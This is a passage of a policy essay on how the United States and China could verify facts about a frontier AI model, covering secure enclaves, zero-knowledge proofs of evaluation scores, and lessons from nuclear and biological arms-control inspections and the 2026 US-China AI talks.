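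China would write the instructions and choose the tools, so it could stop worrying that the developer had put too little effort into elicitation. However, good elicitation involves reading a model's answers, seeing where it went wrong and trying again. Transluce negotiated access to models' raw reasoning for a related purpose. Chinese testers who saw only a final score would not know what went wrong, and a poor result might just mean that their instructions were bad. If the enclave also released the answers, the testers would leave with useful information.

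Even the score can reveal secrets if China chooses the questions. If the model had learned from its developer's internal documents, China could ask about training methods and have the scoring program mark whether the model said yes. Separate results for 500 questions would give China up to 500 bits of information, while reporting only which of ten bands the overall score fell in would give it at most about 3.3 bits. Washington should therefore insist on a band, and would probably want to inspect the questions afterwards. China would resist the inspection because the questions contain secrets of its own.

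### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for hardware that both sides trust. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to M's weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and China supplies the questions. The developer runs M on its own machines and produces a proof that the answers came from the committed model. China can check this proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. If the proof also covers the score the answers receive under the agreed marking scheme, China doesn't need to see the answers either.

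Researchers have recently made zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation much more practical. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converted a DeepSeek model into a form that supports these proofs. *NANOZK* proves each layer of a model separately, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers a language model's entire computation.

FlashProve, a prototype announced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a freely available model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights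 took about 39 minutes, after which one H100 chip handled about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request took up 18.78 megabytes and could be checked in about 17 seconds. Generating proofs took roughly 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

Generating these proofs is practical for a written exam. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, one chip could finish the proofs for 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each in about 25 hours. For a hacking test with 1,000 attempts of 5 million tokens each, the same chip would need about 17 months, or 500 chips about a day. M is probably larger than Maverick, so its proofs would take longer than these estimates.

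The proofs for that hacking test would also total about 92 terabytes. Moving so much data out of an SL5 site would defeat the cap on outgoing traffic that protects the weights, because a guard can't easily tell a proof from stolen weights disguised as one. Checking the proofs inside the site would solve this, but China would then have to trust the machine that checked them. Shorter proofs or shorter tests seem better.

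Doubts also remain about the software. The team used the proof assistant Lean to show that the protocol is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Proofs of this kind also generally hide a model's weights better than its architecture, since the checker needs to know which calculation to check. That doesn't matter for Maverick, whose design is public, but M's design may be one of its developer's most valuable secrets.

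A proof can't show whether the developer committed to the right model. A version of M retrained to fail at hacking would get a low score with a valid proof. China could reduce this risk by asking for proofs that the same committed weights do the company's everyday work. Proving one randomly chosen request in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the developer's computing. Running a research programme on a deliberately damaged model would hamper the research, but the developer could damage only the model's hacking ability and use N for hacking elsewhere.

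### What answers, questions and scores give away

The value of a set of answers to China depends largely on its size. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges for distillation, far more than the 1,000 answers from one exam. But if China tested M every three months on 5,000 tasks, with 100 attempts at each, it would collect two million transcripts a year from a model that nobody outside the company can otherwise use. Those transcripts would be even more valuable if they included M's reasoning.

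Test questions can themselves be dangerous. A good biology test covers the steps at which people trying to make a weapon usually fail, so anyone who reads the questions learns where the difficulties are. Questions can also reveal a government's worries. If China's hacking test concentrated on one type of controller for electricity substations, American officials would learn which part of the country's grid Chinese experts considered weak.

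Scores can also hint at how a model was improved. Suppose M barely beats its predecessor at predicting text but is three times as good at week-long programming projects. Chinese engineers could infer that the gain came mostly from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, and move their own chips and staff accordingly. They wouldn't know the method, but they would waste less time looking in the wrong place. Sharing broad score bands for a few subjects, rather than a detailed table of 40 tests, would hide most of this information.

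Bucknall and colleagues worry that sharing the tests, as well as the results, could help a rival that never sees M. A precise measure of a dangerous ability gives the rival something to aim for, and an elicitation technique may improve the rival's own models as soon as its engineers hear about it.

### Which technical work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of technical AI safety research rivals could work on together at acceptable risk. They considered whether joint work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on research into verification and shared protocols than on research into infrastructure and evaluations.

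Verification research looks fairly safe because a method for proving how much compute a run used doesn't make the resulting model any better. Its main danger is a hidden flaw that would let one side fake compliance. The researchers would counter this by developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Shared computing clusters are riskier, since either side could misuse them or plant a backdoor. Ordinary testing software reveals little, and Britain's AI Security Institute already shares its own testing platform, Inspect, publicly.

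For evaluations, they recommend staying with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers, or the general science of making tests reliable. That is sensible advice for researchers, but it would do little for the pairing proposal, because Beijing would not attack an American data centre over biased answers, and the abilities that do frighten governments are the least safe for them to examine together.

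Their ranking suggests how the two countries could divide the work. American and Chinese engineers could build and attack the enclave or the proof software together, while each government kept its questions and elicitation methods secret. They could start with FlashProve without a formal agreement, since its code is public under an open licence and Chinese cryptographers can already check it for mistakes.

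## What arms control shows about replacing spying with inspection

China has not yet tested an American model in a secure enclave, but governments have about a century of experience in showing rivals their weapons. No state gave up spying in return for inspections under any of the major arms agreements. Several states did show a rival things it had previously had to spy on, though, and their experience gives some idea of when official disclosure works.

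### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races waste money, so two rivals would often do better to agree on fewer weapons and let inspectors confirm it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom do this because sometimes no level of inspection can reassure one side without endangering the other. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side look wherever it likes. However, inspectors with that much access also learn how to attack the state they are inspecting.

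In their model, state A worries that state B will arm in secret. In each short period, a secret effort costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let *G* be how much better off B is if it arms successfully than if A catches and punishes it, and let *S* be the total that both sides save by keeping an agreement. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, A can make it worth B's while to comply only if

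(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100. If the two states fought today, A would get 60, B would get 30, and the fighting would destroy 10. If B armed first, it would get 70. *G* is then 40 and *S* is 10. If a secret effort costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, A has to detect at least 22 percent of failed efforts in each period. If its satellites and spies can do that, the two states don't need inspectors. If they detect only 10 percent, B has to let inspectors in.

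Letting inspectors in may help A win a war against B. B could always expel them and start arming, which is worth 33 to B here: a 10 percent chance of 70 and a 90 percent chance of 30, minus the 1 it spends on arming. An agreement has to give B at least 33, which leaves at most 67 for A. If the inspectors' discoveries raised the value to A of attacking from 60 to 70, A would attack, and no agreement could survive, however well the inspections caught cheating.

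Hardening an AI lab lowers τ. Two states that could have relied on satellites and spies then need each other's cooperation, so the danger of revealing too much starts to matter. In the model, if cooperation revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and both Iraq and the United States would have gained if Iraq had proved this. To prove it, Iraq would have had to let inspectors search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. But the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspections that threatened Saddam most, and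 senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have noticed the switch in time. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help against Germany. An AI developer might refuse inspections for a similar reason if its best model were worse than its rivals believed.

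Together with the Cold War, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused only part of the races. The evidence that the trade-off mattered comes from what officials said and wrote. It is better for Britain and the United States than for the Soviet Union, whose records of internal discussions are harder to obtain.

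### When a state can afford to reveal a secret

Governments sometimes want a rival to know what they can do. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses military capabilities that may stop working once an enemy learns of them. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret so that the Soviets wouldn't develop countermeasures. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Navy took years to recover some of what it lost. But while the advantage was secret, it couldn't deter Moscow.

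*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2019), a longer study of the submarine case, finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the rival would struggle to counter it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways of listening, and changing the Soviet air defence system's codes and procedures would have been expensive. But Washington reportedly kept quiet about a programme to disrupt Soviet military communications, because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

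The same test is useful for model M. China can't make M worse at biology by learning its score, so a broad score band is fairly safe to reveal. But China could repair a software flaw that M had found or copy a training method if told about them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly distinguishes an ability, which a state may want to show, from the technical data behind it, which the state should hide. But Green and Long mainly explain why a state would want to look strong, which is a different aim from calming a rival.

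They also recommend considering deception, which is a bad precedent if the United States wants China to believe its disclosures. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth technology worked while feeding them false details about how it worked. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

### Open Skies, satellites and missile telemetry

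In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and let each other photograph them from the air. Moscow refused, calling the flights espionage. The United States increased its spying anyway. Within a year its U-2 aircraft were photographing Soviet territory without permission, and from 1960 satellites did so at much less risk.

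Those satellites made later agreements possible. In 1964 Washington proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers under inspection. Moscow rejected inspectors, and American officials privately doubted they could accept Soviet inspectors either. By 1972 each country could count the other's missile silos from orbit, and the two signed the first strategic arms agreements, SALT I. The agreements limited launchers instead of missiles because a satellite could see a silo more reliably than the missile inside it. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success largely to better satellites.

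In the 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or hide forces from them. These means are a state's own tools for monitoring another from outside. Moscow disclosed so little that the negotiators worked from American figures for Soviet missiles. The two promises protected one form of spying, so they are nearly the reverse of the pairing proposal. The United States and China could similarly promise not to disguise data centres or blind satellites, which would help each side track the other's buildings and power supply, but not its models.

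Eisenhower's idea became the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. Once the treaty took effect in 2002, members could fly over one another's territory with agreed cameras that showed details down to about 30 centimetres. Officials from the host country flew along, and any member could buy the pictures. Members made more than 1,500 flights. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia followed in 2021. Both countries already had satellites that showed more, so the flights only added to their intelligence. For smaller countries without spy satellites, the flights came closer to replacing intelligence with official disclosure, although these countries were allies of countries that had both.

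The nearest Cold War equivalent of an AI capability evaluation was missile telemetry, the data on things such as speed and fuel that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. The United States and the Soviet Union listened to each other's tests, and the Soviets began to encrypt their telemetry. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, prohibited encryption that made it harder to verify the agreement. The START I treaty of 1991 went further and required each side to share its telemetry openly, with limited exceptions.

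With telemetry, each state handed over information that its rival had been trying to intercept. The rival could still listen to the broadcast during the flight and compare it with the recordings it received. Those recordings were better than what it could have collected alone, and its own intercepts made them easier to believe.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains why the telemetry exchange shrank in the New START treaty of 2010. The treaty didn't limit new types of missile, so the two sides needed less data on missile performance. They still agreed to exchange recordings from up to five tests a year, for the sake of openness. This is a rare precedent for the sort of disclosure in M's package, in which a government shares performance data without accepting a limit on performance. But the exchange was a small part of a treaty that limited many other things, and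 Russia dropped it along with the rest.

### Inspectors at missile plants and bases

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that could be hidden from satellites, so each side needed to inspect the other. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to its stealth and radar factories.

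The final treaty was much narrower. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors also watched the gates of one missile plant on each side, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore used an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, without revealing much else. The Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

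Moscow accepted inspectors partly because its political leaders changed their minds about the risk. Coe and Vaynman report that these leaders came to think the generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than they were protecting Soviet power. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, says that domestic changes such as a new leader can make arms control possible, which fits Mikhail Gorbachev's rise.

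Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Years later, American intelligence found that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Washington accused Russia of the violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Inspections had been very good at confirming that declared missiles no longer existed, but Washington still needed its own intelligence to find one that Russia hadn't declared.

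New START provides the best evidence of what inspections add, because one country stopped cooperating while the other kept monitoring it. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and relied on several kinds of disclosure.

| What a side disclosed | What it could hide | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Its total of deployed warheads, and the number at each missile and submarine base, twice a year | Warhead designs | Inspections, backed by satellites |
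| The number of warheads on each missile at a base under inspection | The warheads' shape, under covers | Inspectors chose one missile and counted |
| For Russia, 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk | The missile's design | Satellites could follow the delivery |
| Flight data from up to five missile tests a year | Data from other tests | Listening to the test |

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspections caught lies by sampling. If a tenth of the missiles carried more warheads than their owner declared, ten random checks would find at least one with probability

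1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and three years of checks would raise that to about 96 percent. By early 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries had carried out 294 inspections and exchanged 17,516 notifications.

The pandemic halted New START inspections in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, as the U.S. State Department (2023) complained. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data, and the United States soon did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that month that nobody was negotiating a replacement.

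The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence, even without Russia's help, that Russia had not gone far over the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads when it last reported, and American analysts thought it might have gone slightly over for part of the year. They couldn't settle the question because satellites count missiles far better than the warheads inside them. The department added that inspections would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it.

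American intelligence alone could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that even the suspicion of a small violation came from national technical means, and suggests that future agreements could rely on satellites and other remote tools if neither side will admit inspectors. It also predicts that without the data exchanges both countries will plan for the worst, and estimates that their deployed arsenals could nearly double if each loaded every available warhead. This supports the fear that a state with less information will assume more danger, though it is a forecast.

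Under the pairing proposal, the rival keeps official disclosure but loses much of its intelligence. No nuclear treaty tested that arrangement. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* described satellites and other national means of monitoring as backing up the whole inspection system, and neither the United States nor Russia ever offered to give them up.

### The failed attempt to verify the end of the Soviet germ weapons programme

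The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a supposedly civilian network of laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. From 1987 members of the convention exchanged yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and other relevant work, and Moscow submitted misleading ones while its secret programme continued. This is the closest historical case to official disclosure that a rival can't check.

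The truth came largely from a lucky break for British intelligence, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, beginning with non-military ones. British and American teams went to Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the West, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits led mostly to disputes. Fermenters and freeze-dryers can make vaccines or weapons, and staff can clean them before visitors arrive. The Russians claimed to have found suspicious equipment in America, while Russia never opened its main military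 laboratories. The effort lapsed in the mid-1990s.

The United States also had secrets to protect. In their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that the United States gave up the chance of routine inspections in Russia mainly to shield its own biodefence work. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, citing risks to biodefence and to companies' trade secrets.

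Disclosure did not replace intelligence in this case, and without Pasechnik the visits might never have happened. An AI laboratory is more like a biology laboratory than a missile silo, because the same equipment can be used for harmless and dangerous projects, and outsiders see little of either.

### Information barriers and a zero-knowledge test for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a problem much like testing M without seeing its weights. If a country says that a sealed container holds a warhead due for destruction, an inspector needs to know whether the warhead is real. Measuring the radiation would show whether it is, but it would also reveal the warhead's design.

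Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and shows only a red or green light. It might check, for example, that the container holds more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002, but no treaty has used one on warheads. The host country worries that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose one for the test and another to take apart.

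*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The method compares a questionable warhead with one that the inspector already believes is real.

1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, for example by picking one at random from a deployed missile.
2. The host works out in private how many neutrons would pass through a real warhead to each detector behind it. For detector *i*, call this number *N*ᵢ.
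3. The host secretly loads each detector with *N*max − *N*ᵢ counts, where *N*max is a number both sides know. This is like a photographic negative of the warhead.
4. The inspector decides at random which set of loaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the questionable one.
5. The host fires neutrons through both warheads, and the inspector reads the detectors.

If both warheads are real, every detector should show

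(*N*max − *N*ᵢ) + *N*ᵢ = *N*max.

The inspector sees the same number on every detector, apart from random variation of about √*N*max, and learns nothing about the design. If *N*max is 5,000, that variation is about 71. Suppose a detector should receive 2,000 neutrons, but the host has removed some metal and 10 percent more get through. The detector will show about 5,200, which is 200 above the expected figure and nearly three times the usual variation. Neighbouring detectors will probably read too high as well.

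A cheating host could load one set of detectors to match the dummy. But it doesn't know where the inspector will put that set, so it has a 50 percent chance of being caught each time. After five independent rounds, the chance of catching it is about 97 percent. Glaser and colleagues suggested detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles in a gel, because these need no electronics that someone could tamper with. But an honest host has to load them carefully, because a mistake would make the counts uneven, and the pattern may reveal something about the warhead.

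The 2014 paper tested the idea only in simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built a version and used it on small cubes of aluminium and steel. It detected changes in the arrangement of the cubes without recording the original pattern. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at MIT demonstrated a different method on mock warheads containing depleted uranium. They used high-energy photons, which make each isotope emit its own pattern, and a foil whose secret composition scrambles the result. Their test distinguished mock-ups of genuine warheads from mock-ups of fakes. These are real achievements, but inspecting a warhead in a military facility, with two suspicious governments watching, would be harder than testing metal cubes and mock-ups.

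The warhead test solves a problem that hardly exists for AI, since hashes already show whether two files of weights match. It does not help establish what a model can do. It also fails if the reference warhead is a dummy, just as a check on an AI model would fail if the developer submitted the wrong model. Choosing the reference warhead from a deployed missile guards against this, and proofs from a company's everyday work would do the same for M.

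### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A missile is in one place at a time. Under New START, each missile carried its own identifying number, and moving one from a factory to a base took long enough for a satellite to see it. A ten-terabyte file of weights can be copied over a ten-gigabit connection in a little over two hours, leaving the original in place. A serial number in the file would be useless because every copy would have the same one. Inspectors can count chips or guard the places where M is stored, but they can't count copies of M the way New START's inspectors counted warheads.

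A leak would also do more damage than in nuclear arms control. A Soviet inspector who learned the shape of an American warhead would still have needed plutonium, factories and years of work to build one, but someone who left an AI site with M's weights would need only enough chips to run the model. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, even a small mistake during an inspection could give the inspecting side a large advantage, so less access is safe.

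The American plant at Magna belonged to a private company, Hercules, but it made missiles for the government, which could insist on Soviet inspectors at the gate. An AI developer has its own customers, investors and competitors. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier at civilian sites because these usually hold fewer military secrets, but an AI company's civilian product is itself the secret that needs protecting. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) argues that inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, and that each inspection reveals more unrelated information when the technology is used throughout an economy. Modern AI meets both conditions, which makes it difficult to inspect.

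Nuclear negotiators could also agree on what to count, even when the count was crude. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, and both sides accepted this because they knew roughly what a bomber could do. No similar unit exists for a model's ability, which depends on elicitation as well as the weights. A simple count of models or chips could mislead. Holmes recalls Edward Luttwak's example of Soviet warships, which looked more powerful than American ones because their missiles and guns were on deck, while the better American weapons were hidden in the hull.

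The greatest difference may be how much error each side can tolerate. The State Department found that Russia might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads but did not judge that this threatened American security, since a few extra warheads would hardly change a war in which both countries already had more than enough. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred weapons therefore needs less careful monitoring than a limit of zero. AI could be closer to the zero case, because missing a single hidden model like N could matter more than everything China had verified.

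## What the United States and China have agreed to share

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, and by September they had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They haven't agreed to show each other anything about a model like M, and no treaty like New START covers AI.

### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The two governments had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to another at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced the new round as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats this difference as revealing.

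Talks on AI began in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a commerce ministry briefing, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the AI discussion. They considered a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Because AI is part of the trade talks, economic negotiators are in charge of it, and a tariff dispute could delay discussion of AI incidents. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

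Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would use the term. The Chinese government published its own text the next day and used "AI" instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which otherwise match closely.

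Neither version explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

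The fullest public description of what China wanted next is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. For those talks, it suggests that the governments agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also suggests that they settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Finally, it says they should give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

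The second suggestion goes further than anything Washington has said in public. A duty to report, with consequences for failing to do so, would be close to a rule, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding. He also warned against illusions about how far their interests coincide.

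On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

Trump and Xi then talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

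Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions human control only in general, while the American account describes a commitment about weapons. The two accounts are compatible. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the commitment would work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower statement that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which also included no means of checking compliance.

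### The round due in November

It is unclear whether the November round took place. It would have been the second AI dialogue, since China's commerce ministry counted the New York talks as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 24 November, an opinion piece in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced by then that officials had met.

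Chinese officials had been vague about when the AI dialogue would first meet. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) carried a friendly statement from a government spokesperson on 29 September. But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department responsible, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

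The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which would have left little time to define an AI incident. American officials could perhaps still treat it as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

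### What these channels can carry

| Subject | Position by late November 2026 | What China could learn about model M |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Whatever American officials choose to tell it |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, with no public rules | That M had caused a serious incident |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Nothing about M's abilities |
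| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Washington | How American developers test models, but not M's scores |
| Common definitions of serious risk | Suggested in Chinese state media | Which abilities worry Washington |
| Checked facts about compute, capabilities or custody | Not publicly proposed by either government | Most of the package for M |

An alert conveys only that something has gone wrong. If M worked perfectly for a year, the channel would carry no messages about it, and Beijing might not know that M existed. If Beijing feared American success, this silence would not reassure it.

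The exchange of testing practices is more relevant, but it could help Chinese developers without reassuring Beijing about the American lead. Chinese developers could use American advice on elicitation to improve their own models, as Bucknall and colleagues warned, while Beijing would still know nothing about M.

The exchange could still be worth having, because if the two governments ever share scores, each will need to know what the other means by a score of 70 percent. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" and calls it modest and pragmatic. Two countries that each make their own models safer can compare methods without trusting each other with their models.

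In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri welcomes the incident channel but observes that it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A rule triggered by release would be useful for M if its developer planned to sell it, but it would not apply while M stayed inside the company, where it could already be speeding up AI research.

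### A joint paper on verification

On the day Caixin published Abiri's article, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, released the most relevant unofficial proposal so far. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers how the two countries could check each other's commitments on AI. The twelve researchers who wrote it include Lu Chuanying; Zhang Xueyu; Wang Dong, an international relations scholar at Peking University; Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who studies Chinese technology; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

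The paper draws on past cooperation for precedents and examines what is and isn't possible for these two countries. It then considers how a government can turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. Xi's call for human control needs this step because nobody can test whether AI "always remains under human control". An evaluator with access to a developer's records could, however, test whether a person approved every experiment above a certain size in the past three months. Bessent's military commitment is much harder to turn into a checkable claim. To confirm that a person was involved in launching an operation, a Chinese inspector would have to see inside American command systems, which no American general would allow.

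Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. METR's work at Anthropic is an example of oversight, FlashProve is an attempt at proof, and network taps and tamper-evident data centres are examples of infrastructure.

No single approach would cover the whole package for M. A proof can support a test score, and secure infrastructure can support a claim about custody, but only people with access could ask about a hidden model or M's uses. The easiest claims to prove may not be the ones Beijing cares about most.

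The paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. It says that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. Because it is mainly about shared commitments, it doesn't claim that a country should disclose facts about a secured model without one. Even so, it is encouraging that researchers from both countries agreed on a text about verification in the same month that Washington tightened its chip controls.

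### The letter on pacing AI development

American developers had asked for similar tools four months earlier. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers published a letter asking the US government to support technology that would help people deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* explains that neither country is likely to slow down unless it can tell whether the other is doing the same, and that with verification neither would have to rely on the other's word.

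The letter matters for disclosure because its signers work for the companies that hold the facts. Washington would need the developer's records to tell Beijing how much of the developer's research M performs. The signers were at least willing to see someone build the equipment for checking such things. But they were asking for research, and many might object if it were first used to inform China about their best unreleased model.

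The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged Trump and Xi to discuss pacing at their September meeting and issue a joint statement on it. It argued that efforts to control AI were short of time rather than chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could work together to create more time. The presidents agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel instead, and neither government's published text on them mentions pacing.

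Without an agreed limit of that kind, verified facts would do less to calm a rival that fears falling permanently behind.

### What state law already puts in public

Beijing can also read documents that American law requires AI developers to publish. The main such law for now is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, what level of ability would trigger extra precautions, and how they secure unreleased weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

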